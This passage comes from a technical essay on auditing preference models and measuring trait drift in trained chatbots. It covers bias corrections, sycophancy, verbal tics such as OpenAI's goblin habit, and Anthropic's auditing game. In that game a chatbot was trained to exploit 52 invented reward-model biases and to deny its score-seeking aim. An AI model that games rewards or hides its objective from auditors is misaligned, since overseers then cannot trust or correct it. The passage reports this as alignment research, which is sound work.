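It is less clear that the damage should be called substitution. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by only 4. A small chatbot may answer worse when it has to be brief, in which case most of the loss would be overcorrection, accompanied by a slight rise in confidence. To test this, one could repeat the training with an extra penalty that holds confidence steady and see whether accuracy recovers.

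Lamparth and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty, λ, in advance instead of basing it on a measurement of how much the preference model relied on length. In Fein and colleagues' mathematics test, the same model was already biased against padded solutions. Subtracting 8 points per 100 tokens may have given it a strong new bias against length, in which case the experiment would be better evidence about excessive penalties than about careful corrections.

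There is still good reason to expect trouble with this pair of traits. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and preference models already tend to score hedged answers lower. Other pairs may behave differently. In the same experiment, the rate at which the chatbot gave in to users did not change significantly. Yet Lamparth and colleagues had found that when other chatbots answered questions about personal conflicts, the answers endorsing the user were shorter, which might have suggested that a length penalty would increase agreement. The two tests measured different kinds of sycophancy, but the result is a reason not to predict substitution from a correlation alone.

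After Huang and colleagues' correction, AllenAI-Llama-8B picked a correct mathematics solution from 64 candidates in 67.9% of cases, down from 71.5%, even though the correlation across all prompts had suggested that the correction worked. Nobody measured other traits in the chosen solutions, so the drop could be due to either overcorrection or substitution. Fein and colleagues' own correction raised average accuracy on the mathematics problems from 62.1% to 62.8%. On general prompts, it improved the chosen answers for four of the five preference models, according to a judge whose verdicts were adjusted for length.

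Together, the theorem and the experiment establish that a developer can't use a benchmark to rule out that a correction has moved a bias elsewhere. That justifies asking for more evidence from anyone who claims to have removed a bias. The experiment covered only one small chatbot, one preference model and one trait, so it can't establish that corrections generally move a bias elsewhere. I wouldn't conclude much more until somebody repeats it with estimated corrections on several base models.

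### What the published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works that propose or test ways of reducing bias in preference training. None reported enough to certify success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of those the evidence comes from the re-evaluation of Huang and colleagues' and Fein and colleagues' corrections. Another twelve found that the answers produced by training or selection improved, but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other traits. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the quality of those answers. None of the 30 measured the confidence that the trained chatbot stated in its answers.

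Some of the twelve corrections with improvements may well be clean successes, but readers have no way to tell.

They propose testing the correction on the answers it leads to. Developers should train a chatbot against the corrected preference model, or at least run best-of-N with it, and compare the answers with those obtained using the original preference model. Whichever trait they meant to correct, they should measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, and do this for at least two base models from different families. Best-of-N takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but its results can differ.

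If quality falls after a correction, testing a weaker version can help explain why. Suppose removing the whole reward for length makes answers worse, but removing half of it makes them better than before. Then the developers overcorrected and can scale the correction back. If every partial correction also makes answers worse, length may have carried real information about quality, and a smaller correction won't fix that.

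The remedy still requires a list of traits to measure. Lamparth and colleagues say that a clean result shows only that no substitution occurred among those traits, so the audit would miss a new reward for a writing style that isn't on the list. Their categories also use averages, so a correction that made a chatbot overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history might not change its average confidence.

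### Preference models built from named parts

Another way to address opacity is to build a preference model from named traits, so that anyone can see what it rewards. *From Constitutions to Control* does this with Claude's constitution. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the document into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Each item has a definition, a scale and grading instructions. They used the 89 items that varied enough in their experiments, plus any they wanted to adjust. A language model grades each answer on every item, and the answer's score is a weighted sum of the grades.

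The researchers discovered the positive weight on sycophancy by fitting the weights to a judge's constitution-guided rankings. They could see it in the list of weights and change it before training. In an ordinary preference model, an auditor would have had to test for sycophancy to find the same reward.

Sycophancy grading is also more careful than a search for agreeable phrases. The grader compares the answer with fresh answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. A difference in substance is evidence of sycophancy, because an answer that agrees with the user for good reasons should stay the same without the opinion.

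Even so, a visible weight on sycophancy identifies a reward that the developers should look into, but it doesn't establish what the judge liked about the sycophantic answers. As in any regression, an appealing quality that the rubric leaves out or the grader misjudges will add to this weight if sycophantic answers tend to have it. The same language model graded the items and ranked the answers, so its misunderstandings could affect both the grades and the rankings.

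The more convincing evidence comes from training. The researchers fine-tuned chatbots on the highest-scoring candidate answer to each prompt. When they penalised sycophancy, the resulting chatbots became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics absent from training, so the item evidently measures something close to sycophancy. Changing the weights on liberal and conservative argument also shifted the chatbots' political lean predictably, with little effect on harmfulness.

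Giving traits separate names doesn't guarantee that they are separate behaviours. A higher weight on fulfilling requests made the chatbots more helpful but also more harmful, since some requests are harmful. The researchers recognise the danger of substitution and wanted a rubric broad enough that changing one behaviour wouldn't shift behaviours the rubric leaves out. The 89 items in use are a better safeguard than a list of seven traits, but they still cover only the behaviours somebody wrote down.

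A readable preference model also does not explain an unreadable one. On prompts about helpfulness and harm, the rubric models based on Gemma and Qwen agreed with ordinary preference models about as often as the ordinary models agreed with one another. Agreement was weaker for the rubric model based on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, and it was also weaker on other kinds of prompt. A developer who wants readable reasons has to train chatbots with the rubric model itself.

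### Testing the names in ArmoRM

In a rubric model, a grader at least reads a definition of each item, whereas ArmoRM produces its named scores inside the network. It has 19 outputs, or heads, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small additional network uses the prompt to set each head's weight in the final score. The final score can be good even if some heads don't measure the traits they are named after, because the weighting can compensate.

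An informal audit, which has not been peer-reviewed, tested the heads on several datasets. On a sample of 800 human choices from HH-RLHF, only one of the 19 heads scored the chosen answer higher in at least 65% of pairs. The audit then used HelpSteer2, where people rate answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities that share their names with ArmoRM heads. For each quality, it collected pairs whose ratings differed by at least 2 points on that quality and by no more than 1 on the others.

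| Head | Agrees with the choice in HH-RLHF | Agrees with the matching HelpSteer2 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

The low agreement rates in the HH-RLHF column are little evidence about whether the heads measure the traits they are named after. People have no general reason to choose the wordier answer, so a perfect verbosity head could agree with them less than half the time. In part of that dataset, people chose the less harmful answer, which is often a refusal, and a head that correctly measures helpfulness should give refusals a low score.

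When the pairs isolate the named quality, the verbosity head clearly measures verbosity, and the complexity head probably measures complexity, although that figure comes from only 35 pairs. The evidence for the helpfulness head is much weaker. Four other heads agreed with the helpfulness ratings slightly more often than it did (71–72% against 67%). That difference is small for 200 pairs, but it gives no reason to think the helpfulness head measures helpfulness in particular.

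The helpfulness and correctness heads are also hard to use separately, because their scores have a rank correlation of 0.94 across the HH-RLHF answers. Some correlation is natural, since correct answers are usually more helpful. But with a correlation this high, a developer who shifted weight from correctness to helpfulness would barely change the ranking of answers like these.

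## Checking the audit against the trained chatbot

An audit of a preference model is effectively a forecast of how a chatbot trained against it will behave. Developers can check the forecast with a behavioural evaluation, which measures the same traits in the chatbot's answers. A chatbot may never pick up a trait that the preference model rewards, or it may acquire a habit that nobody thought to audit, as OpenAI's chatbots did in 2025 when they began to mention goblins.

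### Counting a trait before and after training

The simplest way to measure drift is to give the chatbot the same prompts before and after training, run the same detector on both sets of answers, and subtract one frequency from the other. The sample size needed depends on how common the trait is. With 500 answers in each sample, the frequency of bullets can differ by 6 percentage points through chance alone if about half of the answers have them, and a trait that occurs in 1 answer in 10,000 probably won't appear in either sample.

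Pet words are rare, so counting them takes a lot of text. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of a small Llama model by giving each the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to complete. One version had only been pretrained. The other had also been through instruction tuning, safety training and DPO on preference data. Each wrote over 2 million words. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the pretrained version's text to 51.4 in the other's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The version with the extra training used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained one did, and it used all but one of them significantly more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

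The increase for "nuanced" is more than 8,000%, but the earlier version used the word only once or twice. The list also includes "radar" and "theanine" (a compound in tea), which raters are unlikely to reward. A few abstracts about theanine could account for all the extra uses of that word, and a significance test that treats every word as independent doesn't allow for that.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like the overused words. They built 30 pairs of abstracts on the same topics and of similar length, one with many of the words and one with few. In 4,039 ratings, people chose the abstract with many of the words 52.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is an advantage of about 0.1 points. Even if "nuanced" alone accounted for the whole advantage, the ideal training formula would need a β of about 46 to produce the observed rise. The raters' preference is therefore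 in the same direction as the drift, but something else in the later version's training may account for much of the drift's size. Starting the comparison from the version just before preference training would have excluded the other training stages.

A high count for a word isn't a fault in itself, since "nuanced" may be the right word for a mixed set of findings. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and recommends comparing a chatbot's text with writing that has a similar purpose and audience.

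An auditor who measures only the finished chatbot may blame the preference model for a habit the chatbot learned earlier. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 741 saved versions of 30 open models, from early pretraining to release. In one test item, a person puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, for instance that this was wrong. The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The researchers measure sycophancy by how much more often the model abandons the first verdict after the opposing opinion than after the neutral remark.

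The neutral remark is an important control because, at the end of the first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time without any pressure. Its extra rate under pressure then rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when its developers added instruction-style data and before any preference training. Across 29 of the models, the stages after pretraining changed the extra rate by a median of 11 points, raising it in some and lowering it in others.

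A small change in the average can hide larger changes on individual prompts. Huang and Cai found that training after pretraining mostly determines which questions a released model gives in on. For Tülu-3 8B, using the version saved after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting those questions. Using a model trained from the same starting point by another route removed only 19%. An auditor should therefore compare the chatbot before and after training on each prompt as well as on average.

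### Targeted tests and monitoring in use

A general sample of prompts gives few chances to see a habit tied to one subject. If 1 prompt in 200 asks for a recipe, only about five of 1,000 prompts will. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, studied a chatbot they had trained to have many odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. They had Claude write 100 prompts for each habit they tested. For chocolate, it wrote questions about dishes where chocolate doesn't belong, such as sushi rice.

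When answers were scored for training, a language model judged separately whether a habit was applicable and whether the chatbot had applied it. Separating the two questions matters most for habits of omission. One of the habits was never advising the user to see a doctor, and an answer about tennis balls that mentions no doctor isn't an example of it. The useful figure is the share of answers showing the habit among those where it is applicable.

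That share alone isn't enough for a developer to estimate how often users will see the habit, because the frequency also depends on how often they ask for recipes. Questions chosen to make the habit obvious may also produce it at a different rate from ordinary questions.

Monitoring real conversations can reveal habits that no test prompt was designed to catch. But users' prompts change over time along with the chatbot, so a rise in its use of "goblin" might only mean that users are asking about goblins in a new game. Developers can partly check this by comparing different settings of the product, because a change in public interest should affect most of them. Monitoring also detects a habit only after it has reached users, and outsiders rarely have access to the conversations.

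### Comparing feedback with chatbots

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measure the same 40 traits in human choices and in chatbots. For each trait, a language model marks which of two answers to the same prompt shows more of it. They compare these marks with which answer people picked to study human choices, and with which answer a particular chatbot wrote to study that chatbot.

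Both comparisons use the same measure,

strength = κ × relevance.

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer clearly shows more of the trait. κ is agreement beyond chance, which here equals twice the rate of agreement minus 1. Suppose one answer is clearly more structured in 60% of pairs, and people choose the more structured answer in 64% of those. Then κ is 0.28, and the strength, which is relevance times κ, is 0.17. A trait that people always favour but that rarely differs between answers gets a low strength, because it explains few of their choices.

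In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 2024, people favoured structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) most, followed by factual correctness (0.11). In MultiPref, where several annotators judged the same answers, the strength for verbosity was about 0.31 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. A developer who replaces expert labels with a language model's labels would therefore probably train a preference model that favours long answers more strongly.

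Findeis and colleagues also compared how two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta chatbot from April 2025, answered the same prompts. Meta had released one version publicly and entered the other, an experimental version, in Chatbot Arena.

| Trait | Strength in Chatbot Arena choices | Strength in the experimental version, compared with the public one |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.97 |
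| More concise | −0.09 | −0.75 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 | −0.03 |

A strength of 0.97 means the experimental version gave the more verbose answer in at least 98.5% of the pairs where the two differed. It also used more bold and italics (0.96) and a more enthusiastic tone (0.95). The signs match on all four traits in the table, as they would if Meta had tuned the experimental version to please Arena voters, but the study has no measurements of that version before any such tuning. Enthusiasm wasn't among the five traits that voters favoured most, so a forecast based on the votes would have missed one of the largest differences.

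The sizes of the values in the two columns aren't comparable, because the first column describes a tendency in the choices of many people and the second describes a consistent difference between two chatbots. "More verbose" and "more concise" sound like opposites but don't get exactly opposite values, which is a further sign of how much the wording of a trait matters.

The same method can track chatbots over time. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 prompts to successive versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and compared each answer with one from GPT-4o. The three families came to compliment users at similar rates, but their use of bold and italics differed considerably. ChatGPT's traits changed more between versions than Claude's or Gemini's.

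Neither half of the method examines a preference model. An auditor could include one by treating it as another annotator that always picks the higher-scoring answer. The auditor could then compare strengths for the annotators, the preference model and the chatbot on the same list of traits, which would help locate the stage at which a trait became stronger. The strengths would still be correlations, as Findeis and colleagues stress.

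### Four possible results

When an auditor has measured a trait's controlled effect on the score and its drift in the chatbot, there are four possible combinations.

| Preference model | Chatbot after training | What this suggests | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards the trait | Shows it more often | The reward probably contributed | Train again without the reward |
| Rewards the trait | Doesn't show it more often | The base model almost never or almost always had the trait, training was weak, or another reward opposed it | Repeat with stronger pressure and with each new base model |
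| Doesn't reward the trait | Shows it more often | The trait accompanies something rewarded, or comes from another reward or training stage | Look for accompanying traits, then examine the other rewards and the fine-tuning data |
| Doesn't reward the trait | Doesn't show it more often | No sign of a problem with this trait on these prompts | If the trait is common anyway, look at earlier training |

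The first result is the least surprising, but it doesn't prove causation. In the toy example, the reward for completeness caused most of the rise in bullets.

A preference model may reward a trait that the trained chatbot has not drifted toward. Triple spaces would probably produce this result. The reward can still matter later because it remains in the preference model, and a developer may use the same model on a chatbot that does have the trait, or train for much longer. It makes sense to record the reward and measure again, though it may not be worth correcting, because corrections can have side effects.

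A trait may become more common in the trained chatbot even though the audit found that the preference model doesn't reward it. An auditor has reason to doubt the measurement if the counterfactual pairs were few or came from different kinds of prompts. But the audit can also be correct and the trait can have another cause. Developers often use several rewards and several rounds of fine-tuning, and a chatbot can learn a habit from any of them.

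A trait may be a problem even when the preference model doesn't reward it and training doesn't make it more common. Many of the models that Huang and Cai studied already gave in to users before any preference training. If a developer wants less of such a trait, a neutral preference model isn't enough, because training for higher scores from that model doesn't directly discourage the trait.

### The goblins

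OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced one of ChatGPT's habits back to a reward. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. It hasn't published the absolute rates, so outsiders can't tell what share of answers contained either word.

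Goblin mentions rose more sharply with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT offered. Nerdy produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its answers averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT answers. Some of this could come from the personality's standing instructions, which asked for playful language.

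The investigators next used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

That result compares rewards for answers to the same prompt without controlling for other differences between them. The answers with goblins may also have been livelier or funnier, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing each goblin with a plainer metaphor and scoring the answer again would have isolated the word's effect. The 76.2% also counts every dataset with a positive gap, however small. If the words made no difference, about half of the gaps would still be positive, and OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were. It also doesn't specify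 whether the reward came from a preference model trained on comparisons or from a language model following grading instructions, though an audit by traits could have examined either.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the chatbot had the Nerdy instructions, yet the chatbot also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked these mentions with and without the instructions during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, though from a lower starting point without the instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy condition to the other.

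Fine-tuning could then reinforce the trait. Developers reuse some of a chatbot's answers as examples for later training, so if rewarded answers mention goblins, the next model learns from text that mentions them more often. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were justified.

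Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread outside OpenAI. They fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on answers that always included the word "Goblin", each time under a single system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), then tested them under other prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but stayed mostly with the training prompt in some other cases. Across four behaviours and 15 training prompts, habits tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state closer to its default. The correlation between distance from the default and narrowness of spread was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

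The goblin experiments show that a goblin habit can spread beyond the prompt used in training, and that the amount of spread varies greatly. An auditor who finds that a preference model rewards a trait under one set of instructions should therefore also test the chatbot without those instructions. The experiments don't reproduce what happened at OpenAI, because they used supervised examples rather than rewards, and every example contained the word "goblin".

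OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of training data. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when the personality was retired, but they would have fallen whatever the original cause, because users could no longer choose the setting where most of them appeared. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI responded by adding an instruction in Codex not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

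The explanation is plausible, and each piece of evidence supports it. But the account doesn't describe a chatbot trained without the Nerdy reward and with everything else the same. That test would show how much of the habit the reward produced and help separate the reward's effect from that of the recycled examples.

OpenAI noticed the goblin habit before it examined the reward. A fixed list of common traits would probably not have included goblins. An automated search might have identified creature metaphors as a possible trait, but only if it covered the Nerdy reward and used answers written under the Nerdy instructions. An audit of the rewards for ordinary conversations might have found nothing wrong, even though goblins became more common in those conversations too. In the table of four results, goblin mentions in ordinary conversations would belong with the traits that become more common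 without a reward.

### A chatbot taught 52 biases

In the goblin case, investigators started with a habit and looked for its cause. Anthropic gave its own researchers a similar problem with a known answer. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) summarises the study, which used the small chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku and 52 invented preference-model biases. One was that preference models score recipes higher when they include chocolate, even in dishes where it makes no sense. Others concerned programming style or particular languages.

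The researchers first trained the chatbot on model-written documents that described the 52 biases as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, holding out the other five. The finished chatbot also exploited those five, as well as new biases that the researchers introduced only during testing. Anthropic concludes that the chatbot had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed preference models reward.

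At first, the chatbot readily admitted that it wanted high scores. To make the investigation harder, the researchers also trained it not to admit this, partly by teaching it that preference models penalise such admissions.

Four teams then investigated the chatbot without knowing how it had been trained. Three had access to a representative sample of its training data. After an open investigation, each team was told about one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with data succeeded.

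The successful teams got the whole list of preference-model biases from the small set of training documents about them, rather than by counting traits. One researcher on the fastest team found these documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the data for text about unwanted AI behaviour worked equally well. The autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the search started from a recipe with misplaced chocolate. Searching the data for similar text found only other recipes, but the autoencoder showed that features related to preference-model biases were active while the chatbot wrote the recipe. Switching those features on and off changed whether the chatbot added chocolate.

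Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from one exercise with four teams. In particular, real training data may not contain a few documents that explain everything. The goblin investigation had no such documents, only many ordinary examples with creatures in them.

### The December 2025 replication

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model, and published the resulting model so that others could test auditing methods on it. They reused Anthropic's documents but replaced the second stage with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled several answers, counted how many of the applicable biases each one exploited, and trained the chatbot to prefer answers with high counts over those with low counts. They again held out five biases, removing any example in which a held-out bias was applicable or applied.

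Sheshadri and colleagues tested five trained and five held-out biases with 100 prompts each. DPO increased the exploitation of both groups. Ordinary fine-tuning on the high-count answers increased exploitation of the trained biases but reduced exploitation of the held-out ones below its level after training on the documents alone. They suggest that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias was applicable but the answer didn't apply it. Fine-tuning would then have taught the chatbot not to apply that bias. DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, and an omission common to both doesn't affect that contrast.

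The chatbot was also less likely than Anthropic's original to reveal its objective. After being trained not to confess, it almost never did, even to an automated interrogator that had been given the objective. Two indirect ways of prompting for an admission had worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the original, and both essentially failed on this one.

Later methods have recovered parts of the list. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of added weights that makes a model describe its learned habits. Over 100 general questions, the replicated chatbot reported having 16 of the 52 biases with these weights, including one held-out bias, and only two without them. It never stated that it was trying to get high scores from preference models.

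*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that the replicated chatbot and the original Llama model give to each possible next token in unrelated text. The tokens whose probability rose most included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic", and they pointed to at least a third of the biases. But the chatbot had been trained on documents about chocolate in recipes, so the word could become more probable even if the chatbot never added chocolate to a recipe. The method is useful for deciding which habits to test, but targeted prompts are still needed to find out whether the chatbot has them.

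### Telling a habit from an aim

Suppose one chatbot has learned 47 separate habits, such as adding chocolate to a sushi rice recipe, and another has learned to do whatever it believes preference models reward, which includes adding the chocolate. If a developer measures only the 47 trained habits, both chatbots may show each one equally often.

The developer can train the first chatbot to leave out chocolate, which removes one of its habits, and repeating this for each habit could eventually remove them all. After the same training, the second chatbot could still exploit any other flaw it learned about, including one that nobody has listed.

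Held-out items can separate the two, because they give different predictions:

| Test | Separate habits | An aim for high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Items used in training | Appear | Appear |
| Held-out items similar to trained ones | May appear | Appear |
| Held-out items unlike any trained one | Don't appear | Appear, if the chatbot has learned that they earn high scores |
| A new preference, described as a preference model's | Little effect | Appears |
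| The same preference, described as someone else's | Little effect | Appears less often |

Held-out items are a weak test if they resemble the ones used in training. OpenAI's chatbots moved from goblins to raccoons and pigeons, but a general tendency to use creature metaphors explains that without any aim for high scores. Anthropic's list also has a few similar biases, such as giving a country's population in brackets and giving a chemical element's atomic number in brackets. A chatbot trained on the first might pick up the second as part of a habit of adding figures in brackets. A better held-out item, from the replication, is using a colour word in answers written in Spanish, which has little in common with chocolate or atomic numbers.

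The documents also complicate the comparison because they describe all 52 biases, including the held-out ones, and training on a description of a behaviour may be enough to make a chatbot imitate it. The right baseline for held-out items is therefore the chatbot that has been trained on the documents but not yet trained to exploit any bias. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the increase from DPO against this baseline, which makes the increase meaningful.

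Even that increase has a second explanation. Every bias in the exploitation training came from the same set of documents, so the chatbot could have learned to do whatever those documents describe rather than what preference models reward. Introducing a new preference during the test avoids this problem. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the chatbot several news articles, one of which reported a preference for a trait such as bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer had that trait. The article reporting the preference attributed it to a preference model in some versions and to someone else, such as an academic reviewer, in others.

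The difference between the two versions grew by 11 percentage points over training for Anthropic's original chatbot. For the replicated one it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The evidence that the chatbot aims for high scores is therefore considerably stronger for the original. The replicated chatbot clearly generalises beyond the biases it practised, but it may have learned something narrower than that aim.

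The news-article test could also help with ordinary chatbots, whose beliefs about their rewards nobody has listed. An auditor can invent a preference without knowing how developers trained the chatbot. Without the academic reviewer, however, a positive result would be hard to interpret, because a helpful chatbot might add bullets for any reader who is said to like them. A negative result wouldn't rule out an aim, since the chatbot might not believe the article or might see no connection between it and the question.
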